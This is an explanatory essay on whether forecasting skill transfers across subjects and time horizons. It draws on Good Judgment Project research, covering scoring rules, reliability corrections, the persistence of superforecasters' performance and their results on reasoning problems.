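# Does forecasting skill transfer across domains and time horizons?

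## What it means for forecasting skill to transfer, and how it is measured

Forecasting skill is the ability to put accurate probabilities on events whose outcome nobody yet knows. Psychologists study it mainly through tournaments, in which many people answer questions such as who will win Mexico's presidential election, or whether the World Health Organization will declare an emergency before September. The organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Some people consistently do better than others. The problem of transfer is whether their record on one kind of question also predicts their accuracy on another.

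Whether forecasting skill transfers matters because the questions that can test a forecaster are seldom the ones on which people most need advice. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about the next few months resolves quickly but may have little bearing on a catastrophe decades away, while a question about the catastrophe itself may resolve too late to help. Leaving the long-run question vague doesn't solve this. As *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out, "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and a forecaster who appears to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is still coming. Tests of language models have the same limit. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) compares them with the public and with experienced forecasters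 on 1,000 standardized questions, but nobody can score an answer until its question resolves.

### Three gaps

The question that matters may be in a different field from the test questions. Someone with a fine record on elections may not know which sources to trust in virology, what usually happens, or which developments are noise. People also learn more from practice in some fields than in others. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cite earlier research in which meteorologists, bridge players and racetrack bookmakers were well calibrated in their own domains, while parole officers, judges and investment managers predicted poorly. Regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn seem to account for much of the difference. So a forecaster's good record may partly reflect the frequent feedback in their field.

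It may also differ in its horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the median question lasted 81 days in data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament that the research arm of US intelligence launched in 2011. A 25-year forecast looks more than a hundred times as far ahead. Over such long periods small disturbances accumulate, and forecasters also need arithmetic that short-range questions barely test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) gives the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 63%, but a forecaster who adds up the yearly risks gets 100%. Over five years, adding gives 5%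 and the correct answer is 4.9%, a difference too small for a short-range test to reveal the mistake.

The event may also be much rarer than anything in the test. A person who forecasts well when the base rate (how often events of that kind happen) is around 40% may be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Finding out whether they can takes a very large number of questions.

An unprecedented decision can require forecasting skill to transfer in several ways at once. Suppose a government must decide whether to permit research on a new kind of engineered pathogen, and it consults a forecaster known for her record on elections and commodity prices. The field is new to her, the harm could take twenty years to appear, and nothing quite like it has happened before. Good evidence that her skill carries over to biology would not show that it also extends to twenty-year forecasts or to events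 without close precedent.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Many tournament papers double these numbers, which makes the worst possible score 2. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%.

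The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the best possible score is 0. It differs from the Brier score in how it treats confident errors. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9% to something that doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998, so the last two are nearly the same. Their log scores are −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9. Anyone who said 100% gets minus infinity and, as Karger and colleagues note, never recovers. They recommend log-based scoring for extreme risks for that reason. A good average Brier score is thus weak evidence about how a person handles probabilities close to 0 or 1, the range that matters for forecasting rare events.

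Accuracy has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 30% of the events a forecaster gives a 30% chance should occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. If 30 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and her Brier score is 0.21. Anyone who knows the base rate can do this, so calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Another forecaster says 50% on half the questions, of which 25 come true, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 come true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts discriminate between the questions, so he gets a better score of 0.17. In the Good Judgment Project data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that overall accuracy was more closely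 related to discrimination than to calibration (absolute correlations of 0.71 and 0.51). Most forecasters in the project were fairly well calibrated, and the best ones stood out for their discrimination.

A forecasting score means little without a benchmark, such as the base rate, the extrapolation of a past trend or, most simply, a forecast of no change. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts in Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation for leader turnover, policy changes and macroeconomic indicators. The choice of questions can also settle the result in advance. Nobody can be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead, and it took little insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. On slow-moving matters, a no-change forecast scores very well. If 5% of a list of borders shift, someone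 who gives every border a 0% chance of shifting gets a Brier score of 0.05 without knowing anything about any of them, though their log score falls to minus infinity at the first shift.

That same 0.05 would be astonishing on close elections, so scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. *An IRT forecasting model* describes the average Brier score as "content dependent" because it varies with the events a forecaster chooses to predict. Timing also distorts the score. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that average accuracy on the longer questions in a later US intelligence tournament improved steadily over the last twelve weeks before resolution, so forecasters who join late look better than those who committed early.

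Researchers adjust for differences in question difficulty in two main ways. The first is to compare each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, then average those relative scores. The second is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill together with each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted it to geopolitical forecasts in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. Both methods work well for ranking people, but a relative score doesn't measure absolute accuracy. A forecaster can score far above her peers on questions where all of them, including her, do worse than they would have by forecasting the base rate.

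### Why a weak correlation can hide strong transfer

Even comparable scores contain luck. Himmelstein and colleagues start from the classical model of psychological testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting skill. Researchers estimate it by dividing the questions into two sets and correlating people's scores on the two.

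Atanasov and Himmelstein did this with random halves for 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters and got 0.74. In the later tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues got 0.36 for 326 volunteers and 0.54 for 547 paid participants. These lower figures are weak evidence that skill was less durable there, because the volunteers had answered only about 14 questions each on average, against 55 for the paid group. They also split the questions by resolution date, so any real change in people over the season lowered the figures.

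The 0.74 needs a qualification, because a person's last forecast on a question was more reliable than their first (0.83 against 0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that this may be because steady effort at updating is a stable trait. If so, part of what tournaments record as skill is diligence in following the news. Such diligence is useful, but it can do little to improve a single forecast about 2050 that someone must act on today.

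Reliability grows with the number of questions because luck averages out. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) may illustrate this. A score for the quality of people's written reasons correlated only 0.16 to 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts, but 0.46 to 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over all their questions. If all questions are equally informative, cutting a test with a reliability of 0.7 to a fifth of its questions lowers its reliability to about 0.32. Long-range scores usually have this problem because there are few long-range questions.

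Low reliability on either side weakens the correlation between two sets of scores. The correction for it goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*. Call the correlation between true skill on the questions tested and true skill on the questions one cares about the transfer correlation. Then:

observed correlation = transfer correlation × √(reliability of the first scores × reliability of the second scores)

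Suppose the transfer correlation is 0.6, the short-range scores have a reliability of 0.7 and the long-range scores have a reliability of 0.3. The square root of 0.7 × 0.3 is about 0.46, so the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × 0.46, or 0.27. Even perfect transfer would produce an observed correlation of only 0.46, so 0.27 reflects more transfer than it may appear to. Someone choosing a forecaster needs to know how well the short-range record tracks true long-range skill. Luck in the long-range test doesn't affect that relationship, so the relevant correlation is 0.6 × √0.7, or about 0.5.

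Running the formula backwards to correct a weak observed correlation can give a very imprecise estimate when the sample is small. With 30 forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.57, and dividing by 0.46 widens that interval to run from below zero to above 1. A weak observed correlation can therefore be consistent with either weak or strong transfer. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays a warning that the correction neither improves the measures nor replaces precise measurement.

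The answer also depends heavily on how reliable the scores are, which researchers may have to guess. In Tetlock's 2005 study, as Atanasov and Himmelstein tabulate it, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on longer-term questions, and calibration inside a forecaster's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. For discrimination, the figures were 0.44 and 0.31. If all the scores had a reliability of 0.7, the calibration figures would correspond to transfer correlations of about 0.76 and 0.56. With reliabilities of 0.5, the first would exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

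The formula also assumes that luck on one set of questions is independent of luck on the other, which is not always true. In a turbulent year, a habitual pessimist may do well on questions about wars, markets and elections alike. If that year's questions are split randomly in half, she will do well on both halves, and her pessimism will look like skill until she is tested in a calmer period.

Range restriction, which occurs when the people in a sample differ little in skill, is a separate source of weak correlations. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a hypothetical tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140. Intelligence would hardly correlate with accuracy in that tournament, however much it matters in the wider population. Under the standard assumptions, a correlation of 0.6 in the full population falls to about 0.35 in a group with half the spread of skill. Reliability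 falls too, because luck affects the scores as much as before while differences in skill are smaller. A study that includes only superforecasters, the top 2% in a year of the Good Judgment Project, can have this problem. Researchers can adjust for it statistically if they know the spread of skill in the wider population, but tournament organisers often don't.

### Three claims about lasting skill

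Discussions of forecasting skill tend to conflate three claims: that a group of good forecasters stays more accurate than other people, that the group's absolute accuracy doesn't decline, and that an individual's rank on one set of questions predicts their rank on another.

Different measures of transfer can disagree, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten forecasters with strong records average a Brier score of 0.15 on next year's questions, and ten ordinary ones average 0.20. On questions about events 25 years out, half of which resolve yes, the averages are 0.24 and 0.25. The strong group is still ahead, but it barely beats a forecast of 50% on every question, and the order of the ten within it may have changed completely. Conversely, all twenty forecasters could keep their ranks while scoring worse than a base-rate forecast, because a correlation ignores the level of the scores. Accuracy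 could also hold up because the distant questions concern borders that rarely move, in which case a forecast of no change would have done as well.

Evidence that a group of forecasters kept its lead does not show that each member did, though it is often quoted as if it did. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters resisted regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scorers to drift back towards average on a second test. That result describes the group, whose members had meanwhile begun working in elite teams. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint on a one-hour test of forecasting ability, reports that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, compared with the quarter one would expect of ordinary test-takers. A third of these highly selected people did not, though noise in a short test may explain some of that.

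An organisation assembling a large panel can rely on a group that stays ahead on average, provided it also checks the panel against a simple benchmark. Someone who has to rely on a single adviser needs reason to think that this adviser's own rank carries over to the question at hand, and that the best available forecast on such a question is good enough to act on.

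## The Good Judgment Project: whether skill lasts from year to year

Most of what psychologists know about whether forecasting skill lasts comes from one tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, organized it. Five university-based groups competed to put the most accurate probabilities on the same events. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. IARPA had hoped that by the fourth year a team might beat the plain average of the crowd's forecasts by 50%. The project did so in the first year, according to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*.

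### The tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Findings about how much people differ in skill therefore come from an unusually educated and willing group.

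IARPA, not the researchers, chose the questions. There were 199 in the first two years, including whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012 and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the new year. Questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102.

Forecasters picked the questions they wanted to answer and could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The project averaged each person's Brier scores over the days of a question and then over questions. It used the doubled scale, as do all Brier scores below. Averaging over days rewards people who keep up with the news, because a mistake hurts their score less if they correct it early. To compare people, the researchers standardised the scores within each question. Pay didn't depend on accuracy. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions got $150 for the first season and $250 for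 the second, and forecasters also competed for places on leader boards.

The average participant who forecast in both years scored 0.30, which is better than the 0.53 someone would get by spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. That baseline is easy to beat, because many questions asked whether something would change before a deadline, and a forecast of no change would probably have beaten it too.

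In the tournament's first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone with a view of the crowd's forecasts, to join a team or to trade in a prediction market. Within each arrangement, some people got about 45 minutes of training in probability, some got training in thinking up scenarios, and some got none. At the end of the year, the project picked the five best performers from each of these twelve conditions, called them superforecasters, and put the 60 of them in five elite teams of twelve. It chose new top performers in a similar way each year. Because every condition supplied five people, some superforecasters may have had worse scores than people who weren't picked from stronger conditions.

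### How much of the ranking lasted

The two most quoted figures come from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book about the project. As AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports them, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next across all forecasters, and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. That correlation is impressive for volunteers, some of whom must have lost interest or become busy between seasons.

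As a group, superforecasters maintained their performance even better than you would expect from those numbers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no evidence of regression to the mean in the second year. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters did not regress to the mean two years in a row.

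Stable skill alone doesn't predict what the project observed. The researchers reasoned that the top forecasters would fall back in the second year if their first-year success was luck, and stay on top if it was skill. But real scores mix the two, so the top forecasters should fall part of the way back toward the average. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, people who are two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 better in the next, even if nobody's skill has changed. Something must have raised the superforecasters' scores by about as much as the loss of their luck lowered them.

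The 70% figure supports the same conclusion. If scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.65 from year to year, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would make the top 2% again. Keeping 70% would require a correlation of about 0.95. These estimates are rough, because the actual scores had a long tail of bad forecasters, and superforecasters answered more questions than other people, which reduces the effect of luck on their averages. The book's figure may also use a looser standard than finishing in the top 2% again. Still, the gap between 27% and 70% is wide, and the elite teams are the obvious candidate to explain it.

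### Selected or made

Once chosen, superforecasters worked with eleven other people who had also excelled, and they had a flattering title to live up to. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues liken the elite teams to a "steroid injection". Superforecasters put in much more effort than members of ordinary teams. In the second year they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61.

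All 60 of the chosen forecasters got this treatment. A clean test would have put a random half of them in elite teams and left the rest where they were, and the 2014 paper describes no such comparison group. It does allow a partial check, because the project had assigned ordinary forecasters at random to work alone or in teams. These are the average Brier scores from the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month, according to when people made the forecast:

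| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Ordinary team members beat people who worked alone by between 0.02 and 0.10. Superforecasters beat the trained members of ordinary teams by a further 0.15 in the first week and 0.09 after that, so having teammates can't explain all of their lead. The rest comes from some mix of their own ability and the benefit of having exceptionally good teammates, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The project concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which seems right but doesn't give the proportions.

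*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence on selection alone because it leaves out the elite teams. The study covered 743 people who forecast in both years. After the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had attempted about 15 of them, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups over the remaining 174 questions. The best group stayed ahead for the full two years. The gap averaged 0.54 on the standardised scale, where one unit is the standard deviation of scores on a single question. Forecasters' averages over many questions vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the two groups were nearly two standard deviations apart in overall accuracy.

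Nobody had given these early leaders a title or hand-picked teammates, so their scores on only 15 questions must have picked up something that lasted. However, comparing the two ends of the ranking doesn't show anything about the order within the top hundred, and much of the gap may be due to persistently careless people rather than persistently brilliant ones. The original random assignments also still had an effect. People whose first-year condition continued into the second year stayed in it, so those who had started with good training or a good team often kept that advantage. Training mattered little here, since it correlated with accuracy at only 0.17, which could add about 0.03 to a year-to-year correlation. Team membership probably added more.

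On this evidence, much of the superforecasters' lead existed before the project gave them any help, and the elite teams kept it from shrinking. A superforecaster hired as a lone adviser would therefore probably be somewhat less accurate than the published scores, because superforecasters earned those scores while working with eleven excellent colleagues and revising their forecasts repeatedly.

### Three hundred days against one hundred

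The forecasts that show skill lasting from year to year were made only a few months ahead. For longer horizons, Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting events 100 days ahead, a claim AI Impacts cites. Tetlock made a stronger claim in his 2015 talk, that superforecasters did about as well at 400 days as regular people did at 80. That comparison came from curves that plot correct alarms against false alarms. These curves measure discrimination but not calibration, so they can't show whether the superforecasters' probabilities at 400 days matched how often the events happened.

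The table above allows a rough check of the lead that Tetlock and Gardner describe. Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, about the same as people working alone in the last week (0.24 and 0.26). These questions ran for at least a month and often for several, so such a lead is plausible. But it depends on who counts as a regular forecaster, because members of ordinary teams scored 0.16 in the last week, far better than superforecasters did in the first.

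Few questions can have tested the claim at 300 days, because the average question lasted about 100 days and none in the first two years lasted more than 418. A question about whether something would happen by a deadline closed as soon as it happened, so the questions still open after 300 days were disproportionately ones on which nothing had happened. A cautious forecaster does well on those. Unless the 300-day and 100-day scores come from the same questions, part of the difference may reflect the questions rather than the forecasters.

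Within the tournament's range of less than fourteen months, people who forecast better on shorter questions also tended to do better on longer ones. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by duration into short, medium and long, scored each person on each group, and found that the scores were positively correlated. A single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the variation.

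Absolute accuracy still fell quickly as forecasters looked further ahead. The superforecasters' average score, where higher is worse, was more than three times as high in the first week of a question as in the last. Forecasters in general were also far too confident early on. When they gave an answer 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues attributed this to a failure to update.

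Good forecasting habits can even worsen scores on a single surprising question. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a lethal clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. The result on one question proves nothing about skill, but it shows that forecasters with good average scores can still do badly when an unlikely event happens.

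A lead worth 200 days of extra warning would be valuable to any government, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate it much further. Even if superforecasters always did as well as other people did at a third of the time horizon, their forecasts 15 years ahead would only match ordinary forecasts 5 years ahead. Tetlock and Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier project had declined toward chance by 5 years, so superforecasters would still have very little to offer at 15 years.

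### What predicts a forecaster's accuracy

Because a track record takes most of a year to build, researchers have looked for cheaper signs of skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues gave their forecasters a battery of tests before each season. Scores on a visual pattern-finding test, a common measure of intelligence, correlated with accuracy at 0.23. Tests of political knowledge came in at 0.18 and 0.20. Active open-mindedness, the tendency to weigh evidence fairly even when it goes against one's own beliefs, managed only 0.10. (The signs are reversed here so that a positive number means better forecasts.)

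All of these correlations are much weaker than the 0.65 for the previous year's accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tests were short and noisy, with reliabilities between 0.53 and 0.71. The forecasters were also a clever group, averaging 8.56 out of 12 on the pattern test, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto, so range restriction has probably weakened the correlation with intelligence.

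That correlation also fell during the tournament, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. The researchers had suggested beforehand that practice might level out differences in ability, and the drop fits that idea. If they are right, intelligence may matter more on unfamiliar kinds of questions than it did late in the tournament, when participants had been practising for two years.

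Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered more than 40 measures of forecasting skill from over 20 papers and ranked them roughly by how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Past accuracy ranks first, followed by closeness to other people's forecasts, then behaviour, such as how often and how much someone updates. Psychological traits come next, and subject expertise, which includes both credentials and tested knowledge, comes last. Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that these are correlations. A forecaster who starts updating every day because good forecasters do so may not become more accurate.

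Traits, working conditions and behaviour together correlate with accuracy much more strongly than any single measure does. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found a multiple correlation of 0.64, practically the same as the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next. But the combined measure is less useful than past accuracy for choosing forecasters in advance, because it includes how hard people worked during the same seasons in which their accuracy was measured, and an organisation can't know that beforehand.

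Whether psychological tests or past accuracy better predicts a forecaster's performance depends largely on how much is already known about their accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues examined this in IARPA's follow-up tournament, which began in 2017 and assigned forecasters to research groups at random so that no group could win by recruiting better people. The tests helped when little was known about a person's accuracy, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results came in. It predicted best when the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and how long before the outcome each forecast was made.

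The number of resolved questions needed depends on the purpose. Mellers, Stone and colleagues needed only 15 to separate the best hundred forecasters from the worst. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise starting with thousands of forecasters and asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months to pick out the top 2%. The numbers differ so much because scores based on fewer questions are less reliable. The 2015 paper reports an internal consistency, a kind of reliability, of 0.88 for the scores. If that figure is for an average over 121 questions, the typical number participants attempted, reliability would be about 0.86 with 100 questions, 0.75 with 50 and 0.48 with 15. These estimates are optimistic, because scores in the follow-up tournament were less reliable at similar numbers of questions.

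### Finding skilled forecasters quickly

One shortcut for an organisation that can't wait for 100 questions to resolve is to test people on things that are already known. In Roger Cooke's method for consulting experts, each person answers factual questions from the relevant field and states how confident they are, and the organiser checks whether that confidence is justified. This measures calibration within an hour or so. But someone who can judge how well they know today's facts may still not know how fast things will change.

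Another shortcut is to score forecasters by their distance from the crowd's average instead of their distance from the truth. The organiser can calculate this score on the day of the forecast, even for a question that won't resolve for decades. It works as long as the crowd is roughly right, because skilled forecasters then cluster near the answer while careless ones scatter. If the crowd is badly wrong, a forecaster who correctly disagrees with it gets a poor score. The crowd seems most likely to be badly wrong on questions without precedent, where the method would be most useful.

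How much the one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test helps to identify good forecasters depends on how rare they are. Suppose 2% of applicants are of superforecaster standard, and two-thirds of those score in the top quarter, as actual superforecasters did. Then about 1 in 19 people in the top quarter would be of that standard, compared with 1 in 50 of all applicants. The test could shorten a list of candidates considerably, but the great majority of those who passed would still fall short of that standard. Superforecasters may also score well partly because they have spent years practising with probabilities, in which case the test would be worse at spotting talented beginners than these figures suggest.

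Researchers validate nearly all these measures against accuracy on questions that resolve within months, so a good result is no better evidence of skill on long-range questions than a tournament record is.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they are more accurate than career intelligence agents. According to *Superforecasters*, an article for general readers from the Association for Psychological Science, the top 60 participants' answers were on average almost 30% more accurate than the agents'.

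The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Tetlock said in 2015 that the figure came from a *Washington Post* article by David Ignatius, who got it from classified sources. Ignatius reported that the Good Judgment Project had outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30%. Professional analysts with access to classified information traded in that market. Tetlock added that he could discuss it only because Ignatius had written about it. Outsiders therefore can't check how many analysts took part, how seriously they traded, or whether the two sides made their forecasts at the same time.

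It is also unclear how much of the project's success came from the superforecasters themselves. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a critical review of this literature, first named superforecasters as the winners, then issued a correction naming the project's best-performing aggregation method. That method gave extra weight to recent forecasts by people with good records, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock told his audience that this last step could make the mass of ordinary forecasters almost as good as the superforecasters. The project's success may therefore owe a great deal to statistics, and it doesn't show that a given superforecaster would beat a given analyst.

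The project beat the price in the analysts' market, not the analysts individually. Tetlock acknowledged that economists would object that a market without real money is a poor one, and he conceded that the tournament had not shown that superforecasters could regularly beat deep, liquid markets.

If Ignatius's sources were right, the analysts' market was no more accurate than a well-organised crowd of volunteers despite its access to secrets, at least on questions with weeks or months to run. But the overall margin covers questions from around the world, so it doesn't show how the analysts did on the countries they knew best.

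## Superforecasters and experts outside their own fields

Superforecasters earned their records on a wide mix of subjects. The same person might have estimated the chance that the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state and the chance that Brent crude futures would pass $115 a barrel. Mellers, Baker and colleagues write that the range was too great for any one person to master, and that superforecasters came from fields as far from diplomacy as pharmacy, photography and venture capital. A good average over such a mix requires some breadth, but it can hide large differences between subjects. Someone who is brilliant on elections and mediocre on commodity prices may still have a good average, so a company that needs commodity price forecasts should not rely on that average alone.

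### From one subject to another

The direct way to test whether forecasting skill transfers across domains is to score the same people on economic questions and on questions about wars, then correlate the two sets of scores. Few researchers have published such a comparison. The closest is Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlations between those experts' scores inside and outside their specialties as 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

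If an organisation chooses between two of these experts for work outside their specialties, it can pick the one with the better record inside them. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, that is the right choice about 63% of the time with a correlation of 0.39 and about 60% with 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Luck in the scores probably makes the transfer look weaker than it is, so a longer record should be a better guide. The experts' own ratings of how relevant their expertise was were no substitute for a record, since they correlated with calibration at only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

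Tournament scores can be highly reliable even if skill doesn't transfer between subjects. Suppose the questions covered ten subjects, and being good at one had no bearing on the others. A forecaster strong in six of them would still do similarly well on both halves of a random split, because both halves contain all ten subjects. Yet you couldn't judge her skill on disease outbreaks from her record on trade disputes. The correlation of 0.74 between random halves in the Good Judgment Project data is compatible with a good deal of specialisation.

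Item response models look more promising because they can put people who answered different questions on one scale, but they do so by assuming that all the events require the same skill. *An IRT forecasting model* and Merkle and colleagues both fit a single ability to each person, so they assume the transfer that a test across subject areas would be designed to detect.

To test the first of these models, its developers took 157 events and compared the number of forecasts at each of six probability levels with the number the model predicted. The model fit poorly for 22 events, which had no obvious subject in common. If skill at economics were quite separate from skill at politics, one might expect the poor fits to cluster in one of the two. This is weak evidence that the two skills are related, since a model can reproduce the spread of forecasts on an event without correctly identifying who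 made the good ones.

Poor fits were more common among events that broke with the status quo (13 of 32) than among those in which things stayed as they were (7 of 120). The badly fitting events also did little to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. The model's rankings therefore rest mostly on questions where nothing changed, so a good rank is weaker evidence that someone can predict a change. Moving from stable situations to unstable ones may hurt a forecaster's record more than moving from one subject to another.

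In the same data, the 91 superforecasters were about one and a half standard deviations ahead of the rest of the 241 forecasters. They can't have gained that lead by sticking to favourite subjects, because every forecaster had answered at least 127 of the 157 events. The gap does exaggerate their lasting lead, because the project had chosen superforecasters partly on those same scores.

Psychologists have also tried weighting people's judgments in one subject by their performance in another, using problems from art, science, sport and a test of emotional intelligence. Weighting by performance in the same subject generally worked better, but in some circumstances performance in the other subject worked just as well.

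Accurate forecasters seem to have some similar habits in different fields. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the written reasoning of people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with the reports of financial analysts predicting company earnings. In both groups, the more accurate forecasters referred more often to past events. But uncertain language went with greater skill on the public site and with larger errors among the analysts. The analysts' errors were not adjusted for how hard their companies were to predict, so those who used more uncertain language may have had harder companies. The comparison also can't show whether someone good at forecasting politics would be good at forecasting earnings, because the two groups were different people.

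### Superforecasters on reasoning problems

Mellers, Baker and colleagues looked for strengths that superforecasters might have outside forecasting. Their first survey covered 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. A second survey six months later covered 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. The regular forecasters had taken part in the same tournaments but had been less accurate, had received no training in probability and had worked alone. The undergraduates had no forecasting experience. The second survey is only partly independent of the first, because 52 of its 67 superforecasters had answered both.

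Both surveys asked what people understand by phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". Participants read statements, such as that China would probably seize a disputed shoal before the end of 2014, and gave their best estimate of the probability the phrase conveyed, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters tended to give narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost impossible" averaged 15 percentage points, compared with 26 for regular forecasters and 33 for undergraduates. They also put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". In the paper, "discrimination" means this distance, which doesn't depend on whether the events happened. However, superforecasters' interpretation of a phrase varied between events about as much as everyone else's.

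The first survey added three tests of logical coherence:

- One asked people to choose between two medical tests. The more informative test was less likely to confirm the favoured diagnosis, and 77% of superforecasters chose it, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.
- Another offered a test whose result could not change the treatment. The shares who rightly declined it were 71%, 63% and 38%.
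- The last asked which two pieces of data would help show which of two teams had sent a coded message. Here 41%, 36% and 32% chose a useful pair, differences small enough to be chance. Someone choosing at random would have succeeded a third of the time.

The second survey included five problems that call for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 engine parts have cracks. A screening device flags 9 of the 10 cracked parts and mistakenly flags 10 of the 990 sound ones. Of the 19 flagged parts, 9 are cracked, so a flagged part has a 47% chance of being cracked. Answers within one percentage point counted as correct.

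| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% correct | 19% | 6% |
| Ball drawn from one of two urns | 29% | 34% correct | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer after a positive scan | 8% | 40% correct | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie from one of two jars | 60% | 55% correct | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% correct | 49% | 44% |

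Superforecasters did much better than the other groups on every problem, though most of them still got three of the five wrong. Superforecasters who answered incorrectly were about as far off as other people who did. On the engine problem, those superforecasters missed by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 37 for regular forecasters and 36 for undergraduates. More superforecasters knew Bayes' rule or thought of applying it, but there is little sign that the rest had better intuition about the answer than other people.

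Coherence, narrow ranges and distance between phrases were only loosely related. Their correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Part of this correlation may come from mixing the three groups. If superforecasters beat undergraduates on two unrelated tests, scores on those tests will correlate in the combined sample even if they don't correlate within either group.

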